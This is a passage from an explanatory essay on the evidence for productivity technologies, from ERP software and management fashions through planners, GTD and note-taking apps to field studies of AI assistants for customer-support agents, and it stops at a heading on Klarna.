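| Market value | +6.3% | +1.6% | +7.9% |

This is close to the reverse of what Hitt and colleagues had predicted, and of the productivity J-curve, in which productivity falls first. Hitt and colleagues suggest that firms started using parts of the system, or cut stocks and suppliers, well before they declared the project finished. Firms may also have begun these expensive projects in good years. None of the productivity changes in the table is statistically significant, and the net effect could well be zero. The data stop in 1998, when few firms had been using a finished system for long. A company on Hershey's timetable would have appeared in the data only as partway through adoption,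 before its worst quarter.

The rise in market value is the strongest evidence in favour of ERP, since share prices reflect the future gains investors expect. But it is good evidence only if investors judged those gains correctly, and they were judging them in the years just before technology shares crashed. Firms that installed only the manufacturing and finance parts of R/3 were no more productive than non-adopters, while those that added the human resources part were 8 to 9% more productive. The researchers suspect that the second group was also investing in better ways of managing people, which would fit the argument about complementary investment.

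SAP supplied the data and one author was his university's liaison with the company, but the article openly acknowledges its main weakness, that success may have led firms to adopt ERP. Some of the "non-adopters" also used rival ERP products, which would make the measured benefit too small. The evidence makes it unlikely that ERP was a disaster for the average large buyer, but it is much weaker as proof of a lasting gain.

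### Fashion as a reason to buy

If the gains were so uncertain, some firms may have bought the software for other reasons. *Management Fashion* (Abrahamson, 1996) offers a theory. Managers often cannot tell which methods work best, yet shareholders and employees expect them to run the company efficiently and keep improving it. Managers can appear to do both by adopting whatever technique people currently regard as the most advanced. Consultants, management gurus, business magazines and business schools, which Abrahamson calls fashion setters, compete to supply such techniques. A management fashion is the shared belief, spread by these fashion setters, that a technique is at the forefront of progress. The belief is short-lived because managers who never changed their methods would not seem to be progressing.

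Abrahamson's example is the quality circle, a regular meeting in which workers discuss how to improve the product. By one estimate, 90% of Fortune 500 companies adopted quality circles in the early 1980s. A later survey found that more than 80% of the adopters had dropped them by 1987, and the number of articles about them rose and fell over the same period. Abrahamson thinks managers also adopt fashionable techniques to deal with real technical and economic problems, which makes it difficult to separate fashion from need in any one purchase.

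In *What Bandwagons Bring*, Staw and Epstein (2000) tested what companies gained from following management fashions. They counted press articles linking each of 100 of the largest US industrial corporations with quality programmes, teamwork or employee empowerment, and adjusted the counts for company size or total press coverage. Because a company can talk about a technique without using it, they also used interviews with managers by another team, which identified 36 of the 100 as serious adopters of total quality management, a company-wide programme for reducing defects.

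The press measures and actual adoption both predicted a better reputation in *Fortune* magazine's survey of executives and analysts, even after allowing for earlier reputation and profits, but neither predicted improved financial returns over three to five years. Companies that had adopted total quality management gained about a third of a point in reputation, on a scale where the average was 6.7. Their chief executives also received larger increases in salary and bonus, though not in long-term pay such as share options, which companies usually tie to results.

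The lack of a detected effect on profits does not rule one out. With only 100 companies, the estimate for total quality management is compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain of about half a standard deviation, which would be large. Staw and Epstein say that data from individual plants, or on defects and customer satisfaction, might have shown benefits.

Ping Wang of the University of Maryland applied the same approach to technology in "Chasing the Hottest IT". Wang (2010) summarises the results in *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology*. The study followed 109 Fortune 500 companies between 1994 and 2003 and covered eight technologies or technology-based methods that had been in fashion, including ERP. It used press mentions, as before, and the companies' budgets for each technology.

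Companies that the press linked with a fashionable technology had better reputations and better-paid chief executives the following year, whether or not they had invested in it, but they performed no better financially. Companies that did invest had lower returns in the first year and higher returns by the third. Once a technology had passed its peak in the press, association with it no longer improved a company's reputation. Wang also notes that, unlike quality circles, most of the eight technologies stayed in use after the excitement faded.

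Some of the published effect sizes are hard to believe. Each $1 million invested is associated with a rise of 0.66 points on a ten-point reputation scale, so a $10 million investment would correspond to a rise of 6.6 points. The direction of the effects is more credible than their size. The study also pools the eight technologies, so the third-year gain may have little to do with ERP.

These are all correlations. An energetic new chief executive might buy new software, talk to reporters and negotiate a higher salary, without any of these causing the others. Controlling for last year's reputation and pay helps, but it does not remove a cause that appeared this year. The studies also do not show motive. Executives gained personally when their companies were associated with fashionable ideas, but that may not be why they bought them. The two studies do show that executives could be rewarded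 before anyone knew whether a purchase had worked, and sometimes without making a purchase at all.

### The crash and the productivity figures

Shares in internet and technology companies also boomed in the late 1990s, though many of these companies had never made a profit. The Nasdaq Composite, a US share index with many technology firms, peaked at about 5,050 in March 2000 and fell to about 1,110 by October 2002, a loss of 78%. US business spending on information equipment and software fell by more than a tenth between 2000 and 2002. Disappointment contributed to the drop in spending, but so did the 2001 recession and the fact that companies that had replaced their systems before the year-2000 deadline had less left to replace.

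Output per hour in US businesses outside farming grew faster from 2001 to 2004 than in the boom of 1995 to 2000. It rose by between 2.5% and a little over 4% each year, and by more than 3% a year on average. Productivity growth should have slowed if the crash had exposed computers as useless.

One explanation is that firms were finally learning to use what they had bought. Another is that they were cutting staff. American employers shed more than two million jobs between early 2001 and mid-2003, and output per hour rises if the remaining workers keep up production. Stephen Oliner, Daniel Sichel and Kevin Stiroh found support for both explanations in *Explaining a Productive Decade* (2007). Productivity growth after 2000 came largely from industries that used information technology, whereas earlier it had come mainly from those that made it. Industries whose profits had fallen most before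 2001 also tended to have larger productivity gains afterwards. The figures therefore do not prove that the software of the 1990s brought delayed benefits, but they do rule out concluding that it was worthless just because share prices fell.

A software company's share price can collapse while its product remains useful, because the price depends on the profits that investors expect the company to keep. Suppose investors expect a company to earn $1 billion a year and value it at $10 billion. Competitors then copy the product, and expected profit falls to $200 million. At the same multiple, the company is worth $2 billion and its shareholders have lost 80%. Its customers still have software that works as well as before, and they probably pay less for it. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value between late 1999 and 2001, while people kept buying books from it. But a tool can be both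 overvalued by investors and useless, so judging any product of the boom requires evidence from its users.

### Useful to everyone, an advantage to no one

In May 2003 the business writer Nicholas Carr published *IT Doesn't Matter* in the Harvard Business Review. He accepted that companies could not operate without information technology, but argued that it had become like electricity or the railways. Such a technology gives a few firms an edge over their rivals until every firm can buy it, and competition then passes the benefit on to customers. ERP suits the argument well, since competitors could install the same package with the same consultants. Carr advised companies to spend less, let others experiment first, and worry more about breakdowns than about missed opportunities.

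Steve Ballmer, who ran Microsoft and had an interest in the question, called this "hogwash". John Seely Brown and John Hagel gave a better answer in a letter to the same magazine. They agreed that anyone could buy the technology, but argued that the advantage came from new ways of working built around it, which rivals could not buy. Hitt and his co-authors had similarly suggested that ERP was so difficult to install that success might itself set a firm apart.

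Andrew McAfee and Erik Brynjolfsson later looked for the levelling that Carr predicted. In *Investing in the IT That Makes a Competitive Difference* (2008), they reported that from the mid-1990s the gap between the most and least profitable firms widened most in the industries that spent most on information technology. This fits poorly with Carr's argument, which implies that firms with the same software should become more alike. But they compared whole industries, and software may not have caused all of the widening.

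## Personal productivity systems, from paper planners to note-taking apps

The executives who bought company-wide software in the 1990s rarely had to enter orders in it themselves, whereas people who buy a paper planner or note-taking app usually use it and can stop paying if it proves useless. Sales should therefore be better evidence of value for personal tools than they were for business software. But many customers give up on one system and then buy another, and it is hard to tell whether those purchases show satisfaction or disappointment.

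### Planners, and the first books

Modern time-management advice dates from the early 1970s, with books such as Alan Lakein's *How to Get Control of Your Time and Your Life* (1973). For *Does time management work?*, Aeon, Faber and Panaccio (2021) searched for quantitative studies of time management and found only one suitable study from before the mid-1980s, so the advice had been on sale for more than ten years before researchers tested it much.

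Hyrum Smith began selling the Franklin Day Planner in 1984. It was a ring binder with space each day for appointments, notes and a list of tasks, which the owner ranked A, B or C. Owners were supposed to base the ranking on the values and long-term goals they had written at the front. Many people got their first planner at a seminar that their employer paid for, and then bought new pages every year. In 1997 Smith's company merged with that of Stephen Covey, who wrote *The 7 Habits of Highly Effective People*. The merged company, Franklin Covey, had sales of more than $500 million a year in the late 1990s, from courses as well as planners. It sold the planner business in 2008 for about $32 million.

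### Getting Things Done, step by step

A daily list ranked at 8 a.m. is out of date by 10 if forty emails arrive in between. David Allen, a management consultant, offered a different method in *Getting Things Done* (2001). His method, which fans call GTD, starts with whatever is on a person's mind that day and leaves long-term goals for later. The book became an international best-seller, according to the BBC's *The psychology of the to-do list*.

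Suppose a school's office manager is worrying about the photocopier lease, her father's birthday, a colleague's request for last year's budget, and her wish to learn Spanish. Using GTD, she would deal with these in five stages.

1. **Collect.** She writes down everything unfinished, large or small, at work or at home, and puts it all in one inbox without judging it.
2. **Process.** She takes the items one at a time and decides what each requires. Emailing the budget takes less than two minutes, so she does it immediately. "Photocopier lease" is too vague to act on. She decides that the result she wants is a new lease signed by June, and that the next physical action is to phone the supplier and ask when the old one ends.
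3. **Organise.** The phone call goes on a list of calls. The lease goes on a list of projects, which in GTD means anything that needs more than one action. Once she has asked for a quotation, she records it on a "waiting for" list. Spanish goes on a "someday/maybe" list, and the birthday goes in the calendar, which holds only things tied to a date. Papers that she will need later go into 43 folders, one for each day of the month and one for each month of the year.
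4. **Review.** Once a week she reads every list, empties the inbox and checks that each project has a next action.
5. **Do.** With ten minutes free and a phone in her hand, she looks only at the list of calls. She chooses by where she is, how much time and energy she has, and then by importance.

The second stage is clever. Many tasks sit on a list for weeks because nobody has decided what doing them would involve, and "phone the supplier" is much easier to start than "photocopier lease". The fourth stage is the weak point, since the lists are only reliable if she keeps reviewing them, which takes time every week however busy she is.

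In 2004 the web programmer Merlin Mann started a blog about such methods called 43 Folders, after Allen's filing system. As Cal Newport recounts in *Welcome to the Post-Productivity World*, office workers were struggling with too much information, and Mann suggested that the right mix of tools would help them cope. Other blogs followed, with advice on index cards, software and email filters. In September 2008 Mann announced that he was turning the site from productivity tips to creative work. He had become uncomfortable with an audience that seemed to enjoy reading about productivity for its own sake.

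### Storing notes, linking them, and chatting

Evernote, which opened to the public in 2008, let people save notes, web pages and photographs in one place and search them from any device. Roam Research, which became popular in 2020, was supposed to help its users think as well as store and find information.

Roam's main feature was the two-way link. A reporter might write a note in March about a delayed bridge and mark the word "bridge" as a link, then link the same word in a June note about steel prices. When she opens the page called "bridge", she sees both passages, although she never filed them together and may have forgotten the first. An ordinary web link would take her from the note to the page, but the page would not show her which notes linked to it. With folders, she would have had to decide in March where the note belonged.

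Enthusiasts hoped that such chance connections between old notes would produce new ideas. They often pointed to Niklas Luhmann, a German sociologist who wrote dozens of books with the help of some 90,000 cross-referenced index cards. His example shows that a very productive scholar can work this way, but he might have written the books without the cards.

The journalist Casey Newton tried it for his newsletter and described the result in Platformer's *Why note-taking apps don't make us smarter*. He linked notes to concepts and to people he had interviewed, and went back to them a few times a week, but the insights did not come. He moved to Obsidian, a mostly free alternative, and then to Mem, while keeping several years of article links in Notion.

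Notion combines notes, databases, calendars and task lists, and users can rearrange all of them. Slack, a chat program for work, differs from the others because employers usually choose it. Its messages go into shared channels, so a whole team can read and search them, while an email reaches only its recipients.

| Product | At its height | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Evernote | Valued at about $1 billion in 2012; 100 million registered users in 2014 | Bending Spoons, an Italian app company, bought it in early 2023, laid off most of the staff and sharply limited the free version |
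| Roam Research | Valued at about $200 million in 2020 | Development slowed and rivals copied the links |
| Slack | Sold to Salesforce for $27.7 billion, in a deal announced in 2020 | Continued as a Salesforce product |
| Notion | Valued at $10 billion in 2021; over 30 million users by 2024 | Added AI features from 2023 |

The Slack price and the Notion user count come from The Spinoff's *How many productivity apps do I have to use* (2024). None of the figures in the table measures output. A registered user may have opened the program only once, and most of Evernote's 100 million users paid nothing, which is one reason the company struggled. Investors valued Slack highly because companies kept paying for it, but a company may keep paying for a chat program because all its staff already use it.

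Nobody appears to have published a good randomised trial of how Evernote, Roam, Notion or Slack affects what people produce. A trial of Slack would have to assign whole teams or companies, since one person cannot use a chat program alone. The best available evidence is indirect, from research on time management in general and on the effect of messages and interruptions.

### Does time management work?

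Aeon and colleagues combined 158 studies covering 53,957 people. Most of the studies used questionnaires to measure how people plan, protect and adapt their time, then correlated the scores with other measures. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Outcome | Correlation with time management | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance, including motivation and initiative | 0.26 | 21 |
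| Job performance, results only | 0.22 | 13 |
| Wellbeing overall | 0.31 | 30 |
| Job satisfaction | 0.25 | 11 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.43 | 9 |
| Distress | −0.22 | 58 |

If job performance and time management both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.26 means that about 58% of people who are above average at managing time are also above average at their jobs, compared with 50% if there were no relationship. The equivalent figure for life satisfaction is about 64%.

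The researchers conclude that time management may be "primarily a wellbeing enhancer, rather than a performance booster", but their results support this only weakly. The ranges of error for wellbeing and performance overlap, and job satisfaction is no more closely related to time management than job performance is. Most of the difference between wellbeing and performance comes from life satisfaction. People rate their own life satisfaction, and usually their own time management, so a cheerful person may rate both highly.

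Most of the studies also measured everything at one time, so they cannot show what causes what. Conscientiousness, the trait of being orderly and reliable, correlates with time management at 0.45, more strongly than any outcome in the table does. It may lead people both to keep planners and to do good work, in which case giving a planner to someone less conscientious would change little.

Training experiments deal with this problem because the researchers try to change people's habits. In 2010 Häfner and Stock randomly assigned 71 employees to a time-management course or a waiting list. The trained group felt more in control of their time and less stressed, but their performance did not improve on any of several measures. Participants called the techniques useful but differed widely in which ones they used. With about 35 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a fairly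 large effect, roughly two thirds of a standard deviation, so it could have missed a modest gain in performance.

Therese Macan had found a similar result in 1996 with 44 employees, whose supervisors rated their work. She did not assign them to training strictly at random. Training had no significant effect on performance, and the trained employees did not report using time-management techniques more often. Their sense of control rose over the next four or five months, but only to about the level of the untrained employees.

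Slaven and Totterdell (1993), in *Time Management Training*, followed 32 people through a two-day course. The participants believed they were using their time better, but the diaries they kept did not show this. Programmers have since misjudged their own speed with AI coding tools in much the same way.

The results for stress are more encouraging. In *Stress prevention through a time management training intervention*, Häfner and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 89 first-year students to two hours of training and 88 to a comparison group that did a different activity. As the semester got busier, stress rose in the comparison group but stayed level among the trained students.

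Some studies find a benefit for work. Aeon and colleagues cite a 1994 field experiment by Christopher Orpen as one of the few with a fairly direct link to performance. But *A review of the time management literature* (Claessens and colleagues, 2007) covered 32 studies and concluded that training seems to improve time-management skills without automatically improving performance. Most participants in this research are students, according to *Effects of time management interventions on mental health and wellbeing factors*, and a student has much more freedom to plan than a receptionist does.

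Together, the trials suggest that a course can make people feel calmer and more in control. They were too small to settle whether it also makes people produce more.

### How a plan quiets an unfinished task

In *Consider it done!*, Masicampo and Baumeister (2011) found a mechanism that may explain the calm. They started from the old observation that unfinished goals keep coming back to mind. They reminded people of goals they had not yet met, then gave them an unrelated task. These people had intrusive thoughts about the goals while reading, and in another study they did worse at solving anagrams.

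Other participants first made a specific plan for the unfinished goal, such as "on Thursday at lunch I will phone the dentist". This eliminated the intrusive thoughts and the loss of performance, even though the goal was still unfinished. The effect depended on how seriously people meant to follow the plan, and those who later carried it out were the ones who had been free of intrusive thoughts.

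This is close to Allen's instruction to write down a next action. Farnam Street's *The Psychology Of The To-Do List* goes further and presents the research as the reason GTD is so effective. But the experiments did not test GTD. They tested a single plan over a short period, while a GTD user may have a hundred next actions on file, including some that are months old and that the user no longer seriously intends to do.

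The findings also suggest why a system can feel productive before it has produced anything. After spending Friday afternoon on the weekly review, the office manager has a next action for every project and nothing nagging at her. Her relief is real and may help her concentrate on Monday, but it came from planning. She would feel much the same on Friday evening if she did none of the tasks the following week. This last point is an inference, because Masicampo and Baumeister measured distraction, and found that people's feelings about the goal did not seem to have to change for planning to reduce it.

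### Interruptions and email

Chat programs and email disrupt that quiet. According to figures from Gloria Mark of the University of California, Irvine, quoted in Platformer, people in 2004 spent an average of 2.5 minutes on one screen before switching. By the early 2020s, they spent about 47 seconds. The figures show a change in habits but don't measure any harm from the switching.

Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, tried to measure in a laboratory how much interruptions harm work. Forty-eight people, most of them German students, played a personnel manager who had come back from holiday to a full inbox. Each answered three batches of twelve emails. During two of the batches, a "supervisor" interrupted every two minutes or so, by phone or instant message, with a question such as how many hot dogs to order for 240 employees.

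People answered the emails faster when somebody kept interrupting them. A batch took about 23 minutes without interruptions and between 20 and 21 minutes with them, with no difference in errors or politeness. On a scale from 1 to 20, average stress rose from 6.9 to more than 9, and frustration and effort rose too. Mark and her colleagues think people worked faster to make up for the time they expected to lose.

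This result does not show that interruptions save time. The researchers subtracted the time people spent dealing with the supervisor, so the whole session may well have been longer. The interrupted participants also wrote somewhat shorter emails, which explains part of their speed. Short factual replies are also easy to resume after a phone call, unlike a legal argument or a difficult piece of code.

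Other studies disagree about what harm interruptions do and how much. *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (Marsh, 2010) adds in the rest of its title that interruptions do not affect stress. Both findings are the reverse of the 2008 result. *Interruption science as a research field* cites estimates of lost working time that range from 5% to about 28%.

In a field experiment reported in *Checking email less frequently reduces stress*, Kushlev and Dunn (2015) asked 124 adults to check their email three times a day for one week, keeping the inbox closed otherwise, and as often as they could for another week, with alerts on. The order of the weeks was random. Participants checked about 5 times a day in the restricted week and 12 or 13 times in the other, and they received and answered about the same number of messages in both.

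Daily stress was lower in the restricted week, at 1.46 against 1.55 on a scale from 0 to 4. Perceived productivity was 3.47 against 3.41 on a scale from 0 to 6, a difference that chance could easily produce. Kushlev and Dunn tested many outcomes and warn that the stress result could also be a fluke. When they asked people at the end of each week how stressful it had been overall, the two weeks came out the same. The participants had volunteered for a study aimed at people who felt overwhelmed by email, and they knew which week was supposed to help.

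### McKinsey's 25%

Sellers of workplace chat could cite a much larger figure. In July 2012, McKinsey Global Institute's *The social economy* estimated that companies could raise the productivity of managers and professionals by 20 to 25% if they fully adopted "social technologies", meaning internal networks, shared workspaces and similar tools. In *Capturing business value with social technologies*, Bughin, Chui and Manyika (2012) explain how they reached the estimate.

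| Activity | Share of the working week | Part of that time saved | Share of the week saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and answering email | 28% | 25–30% | 7–8% |
| Searching for information | 19% | 30–35% | 5.5–6% |
| Communicating with colleagues | 14% | 25–35% | 3.5–5% |
| The rest of the job | 39% | 10–15% | 4–6% |
| Total | 100% | | 20–25% |

The addition is correct, but the result depends on the third column, which comes from a model based on successful uses of the tools. Companies that tried them and gave up could not lower the average. The calculation also assumes that the new channels take less time than the old ones and that people use the saved hours well. Bughin and his co-authors did mention the risk of distraction, and said companies would have to change how they manage people to get the full benefit.

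Nobody has shown that the predicted gain occurred. The forecast was still circulating when Molla (2019) recalled it in *How Slack impacts workplace productivity*. Sharon O'Dea's trade-press editorial, *The Collaboration Community's Big Dirty Productivity Secret*, says that few organisations, if any, ever see such results. This is the opinion of someone in the business, not a measurement, but a gain of that size would free at least one working day a week for every manager and professional, and companies that had achieved it would have had good reason to publish the evidence.

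The second row of the table has some support. Actionable Futurist's *What Managers Need to Know About Slack, Yammer, and Chatter* (2017) summarises a Harvard Business Review comparison of two groups at a large financial firm. The group with an internal social tool was 31% more likely to find colleagues with the expertise they needed. That is useful, particularly in a big company, but it falls far short of a 25% increase in output, and the comparison did not count the time people spent reading each other's messages.

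### What the critics say

Newport, who teaches computer science at Georgetown University, argues in a 2020 New Yorker essay quoted by Roughly Daily that personal systems treat the wrong problem, because office work arrives haphazardly and one person can do little about it. If the office manager sends fewer emails, she still receives everyone else's, and answering more slowly holds up her colleagues. GTD helps her cope with the volume, but only her employer can reduce it, for example by moving requests from individual inboxes to a shared board where everyone can see who has too much to do.

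The experiments fit this argument fairly well, since training had a much clearer effect on how people felt about their work than on the work itself. Kushlev and Dunn likewise suspect that limits on email would do more good if a whole team adopted them. But Newport's remedy also needs testing. A self-employed translator or a doctoral student can reorganise most of the day alone.

Two other critics object to the idea that efficiency is a personal duty. Micki McGee, a sociologist, argues in *Self-Help, Inc.* (2005) that self-help books sold so well because jobs had become insecure. Readers responded by working on themselves, but because that work is never finished, the books prolonged the anxiety they were meant to relieve. Melissa Gregg's *Counterproductive* (2018) traces time management from factory efficiency experts and household manuals to today's apps. She argues that professionals now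 supervise themselves and treat an impossible workload as a failure of self-discipline. A trial could not easily confirm or refute these cultural arguments, but they offer an explanation for why people buy a planner when they might have asked for an assistant.

Newton's simpler objection is that thinking happens in the brain, often while a person stares into space for a long time, and software that stores notes does not do it for them. He allows that the app may not be entirely to blame, because he was taking notes on the same computer that delivered his email, Slack messages and social media. He also hoped that AI would soon let him query his archive directly.

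### What the users say

Many users would reply that the critics are measuring the wrong thing. MIT Technology Review's *Meet the people who use Notion to plan their whole lives* describes a product manager in Vancouver who keeps travel plans, snowboarding routes and his child's funny remarks in Notion. He says he has completed more personal projects in two years with it than in the previous ten, though this is his own account and the magazine chose him because he loves the product. Another user built a database to record her opinion of each perfume in a sampler box. Nobody expects the database to raise her output per hour, so it should not be judged a failure if it doesn't.

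Elena Touroni, a psychologist quoted in the same article, says such apps can make life feel less overwhelming and chaotic. For people who like order, that may be worth the subscription. The trials support this defence better than the original sales pitch, since training's most consistent benefits have been greater perceived control and lower stress. Sellers mostly promised that people would get more done, as in the subtitle of Jeff Sutherland's *Scrum: The Art of Doing Twice the Work in Half the Time* (2014).

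Note-taking apps do not guarantee calm either. In *I stopped using Notion and other PKM tools to be more productive*, a researcher at Imperial College London explains that his notes turned into a "landfill" of stale tasks, links and tags, and that maintaining them became a burden. He went through about ten personal knowledge management (PKM) tools before returning to a pencil, a notebook and a to-do list.

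### Why people buy the next one

Ten tools is a lot, but he is not unusual. Regulars on a forum for users of note-taking software call the habit CRIMP, short for compulsive-reactive information management purchasing. One of them suggests in the forum's thread on *The Rise and Fall of Getting Things Done* that looking for and trying new programs may relieve some of the drudgery of work. The studies of management fashion found that executives who buy fashionable software can gain in reputation, but a person who changes note-taking apps has no similar audience to impress.

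Organising is attractive partly because it resembles work and is easier. Sorting notes by colour gives visible progress within minutes, while a morning spent writing the report they are for may give none. The Spinoff's writer set up a list in Notion, added some things she had already done so that she could tick them off, and wondered whether she was avoiding the rest. A consultant who sets up Notion for clients told her that it is very easy to spend more time trying to be productive than being productive. Gabriele Oettingen, a psychologist at New York University, told MIT Technology Review that Notion might give her structure without getting her going.

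A new system also works best when it is empty. Suppose someone saves ten notes every working day and reviews all of them weekly, at ten seconds each. The review takes about eight minutes after the first week, but nearly seven hours after a year of 250 working days, when there are 2,500 notes. Long before then, most people stop reviewing and their notes become outdated. Moving to a new app clears the backlog, and people credit the app for the improvement. Switching is also easy, because many of these programs can export notes in a common format.

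Timing probably also makes new productivity systems seem more effective than they are. People tend to look for a system when they are unusually far behind. Some would have caught up within a month anyway, when the busy period ended, but those who bought a planner will remember that it helped. Without a comparison group, neither the customer nor the seller can tell whether it did.

When a productivity system stops working, the customer often gets the blame. A post on Mann's site, 43 Folders, describes people who fall "off the Getting Things Done wagon" by skipping reviews and no longer writing things down, and supposes that they are now suffering for it. It allows that some may have decided GTD was a waste of time, but the wagon metaphor implies that the remedy is to resume the system. TidBITS's *The Productivity Pit* (2019), an article on workplace chat, is subtitled "It's the People, Not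 the Tools". McKinsey Global Institute made its gains depend on "the full and enthusiastic participation of employees", so any company that missed the 25% gain could blame its staff's lack of enthusiasm.

Results depend partly on the user, since a neglected GTD list is useless and a team can use Slack well or badly. But a method that works only for people who never skip a week is a poor method for everyone else, so a trial should also measure how many people keep it up. A customer who blames her own discipline has no reason to doubt the next product, particularly if the seller says it needs less discipline than the last. Mann wrote on his site that his own breakthrough with email came on the day he stopped organising his messages and started acting on them.

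## AI assistance for customer support agents

Customer support was the first job in which researchers measured generative AI's effect on the ordinary work of thousands of people over several months. Managers in this industry counted output long before they bought AI, so the evidence is much better than for planners or note-taking apps. Companies have also made some of their boldest claims about replacing people in customer support. Support agents here are people who answer customers by phone or chat, as opposed to AI agents, which are software.

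### An assistant that learned from the best agents

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied an AI assistant at a large American company that sells software to small businesses. Most of its support agents worked in the Philippines, many of them for subcontractors. The agents answered technical questions by chat, from lost passwords to deducting child support from an employee's wages.

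An AI vendor further trained an early version of OpenAI's GPT model on the company's past chats. The data included how long each chat took, whether it solved the problem, and whether the support agent was one of the company's top performers. From these examples, the model learned which replies tended to lead to a quick solution. The vendor also trained it to prefer empathetic replies.

During a chat, the software reads the conversation so far and suggests replies, along with links to technical documents. Suppose a customer writes that he can't track his employees' hours on business trips. If he mentioned earlier that he has the premium version, the feature should work and the agent has to find the fault, but if he has the standard version, he needs to upgrade. The software takes the earlier message into account, while a tired agent handling three chats at once may overlook it.

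Only the support agent sees the suggestions, and the agent can send, edit or ignore them. On average, agents followed 38% of suggestions. The software made no suggestions in 30 to 40% of chats, partly because it gives none when it has too little data on a situation.

### A 15% gain, and who got it

The company introduced the assistant mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021, about two years before ChatGPT. Each agent needed a three-hour training session, only two people ran the sessions, and managers avoided sending a whole team at once. In an average team, 5% of agents had access in October 2020 and about 70% in January 2021. Because agents gained access at different times, the researchers could run an event study. The data cover 5,172 agents, including 1,636 with chats recorded after they gained access.

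Agents who later got the assistant had been solving about two problems an hour. Access raised that by 0.3, or 15%. The average chat had taken 43 minutes and became 3.7 minutes shorter, and agents also handled more chats at once. The share of problems they solved and their customers' satisfaction hardly changed. A cruder comparison, which did not account for differences between individual agents, gave a gain of 24%, but the agents who got the tool were already more productive.

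With an AI assistant, the least skilled fifth of support agents solved 36% more problems an hour, while the most skilled fifth solved no more than before and the quality of their chats fell slightly. New recruits with the assistant were as productive after two months as agents without it were after more than six. Trials of AI on writing and consulting tasks have also found that weaker performers gain most.

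The assistant likely passes on the habits of the best agents, who learn little from their own advice. Consistent with this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that less skilled agents changed their wording more than skilled agents did, and came to write more like their best colleagues. When the software crashed, agents who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, so they seem to have learned something from it. But outages were rare, and the estimates are noisy.

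Customers became politer and asked to speak to a manager about a quarter less often. Among agents with under six months' experience, about 25% of those without the assistant left, compared with about 15% of those with it. That could save a lot of money, since replacing an agent costs $10,000 to $20,000 by industry estimates. But the evidence that the assistant reduced departures is weaker than the evidence that it raised output, because the company may have given it to people it expected to stay.

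Managers decided when most agents got the tool, so access wasn't random. The company ran a small randomised pilot in August 2020, but the researchers could identify only the 22 agents who received the assistant, not the control group. They compared those 22 with other colleagues and found gains similar to those in the main study. In the main study, output also rose in the first month of access, which would be odd if the agents had just been improving over time. Some subcontractors didn't record whether chats solved the problem, so the 15% figure is based on fewer than the full 5,172 agents. It is still a strong result for one tool in one company.

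### Newer systems at Alibaba

Two randomised trials at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, tested newer software and found smaller gains. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report on an assistant that used Alibaba's own Qwen models. In January and February 2024 the company gave it to about half of 5,940 support agents, all with less than a year in the job. The assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it.

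Chats became 1.1% shorter, or about five seconds out of nearly eight minutes. Ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. Customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days, which happened after 38% of chats. The effects were small partly because agents used a suggestion in only about a fifth of their chats. Using one in every chat would shorten an agent's chats by an estimated 4.1%.

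Even 4.1% is well below the American result. Alibaba's assistant worked mainly at the start of the chat, and identifying the problem took only about 36 seconds on average. Its staff already had a searchable library of standard replies. The American chats involved long technical diagnosis, so there was more time to save. The measures also differ, because an agent who handles several chats at once can solve more problems an hour without any single chat getting much shorter.

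As in the American study, the best agents did slightly worse with the tool. Among the top fifth, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted these agents' routine, since they spent longer in other chats before returning to the customer.

The second trial tested an AI agent that talks to customers itself. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 647 workers in August 2024. The treatment group supervised the AI agent on standard problems, about 6% of all chats, and handled the rest themselves. Across all chats, average length fell 3.2% with no clear change in quality. On the standard problems, chats were 16.8% shorter, but ratings fell by 0.41 points.

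| How the AI agent's chats went | Share | Length, against similar human chats | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 35% | 65% shorter | −0.86 |
| Human took over after a technical alert | 44% | 19% longer | No clear change |
| Human took over after an alert about a frustrated customer | 9% | 41% longer | −0.93 |
| Human stepped in without an alert | 12% | 10% longer | −0.52 |

Nearly two thirds of these chats needed a person, and those chats took longer than if a person had handled them from the start. Chats were not randomly assigned to the rows, so the 65% may partly reflect easier problems. Customers disliked the chats that the AI finished alone, although they were no more likely to come back. Wang and colleagues suspect that the AI's style caused the dislike.

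AI agents have improved since 2024. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes five that one company uses. For four of them, customer satisfaction differed by about 1 to 10 points from the score for expert human staff. For the one that deals with overdue loans, it was 23.6 points lower. These are the company's own figures, and customers who reach an expert may have harder problems. Satisfaction scores also don't translate into output per hour, so it is unclear whether the latest systems beat the 15% gain of 2020.

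### Why support work is easy to measure

Thousands of people at the American company did nearly the same job, each working alone. New chats went to whoever was free, so agents couldn't pick the easy customers. Every chat had a start, an end and usually a recorded outcome. A payroll fault could take 40 minutes, but an agent who solves two chats an hour gets through about 300 a month, which is enough for a 15% change to show up quickly.

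More than a third of Alibaba's customers come back within three days, so a chat counted as "solved" may not have fixed the customer's problem. A company that counted only finished chats could reward agents for ending them without helping the customer.

Some other office work resembles customer support, such as checking invoices, processing simple insurance claims and helping staff who have forgotten their passwords, but most professional work does not. A marketing manager might finish one plan a quarter, colleagues might rewrite half of it, and sales also depend on the price and the weather. Her emails are easy to count, but answering more of them doesn't mean she has produced more. There seems to be no good estimate of how much office work resembles support, though it is probably a small part of the week for managers and professionals.

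The features that make support easy to measure also make it suitable for AI. The vendor could train its model on the company's huge store of similar chats with known results. No such store exists for marketing plans, so the same kind of tool would probably have produced a gain of less than 15% in other work. This matters less for today's general-purpose models, which can do much without a company's own records.

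Workplace studies also differ on which workers gain. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compare the support study with a telemarketing experiment involving 40 sales agents and 3,144 customers, and conclude that the results depend on how people and software divide the work. An assistant that advises a novice during the conversation may narrow the gap between workers, while one that takes over the routine part of the work may not.

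### What Klarna claimed

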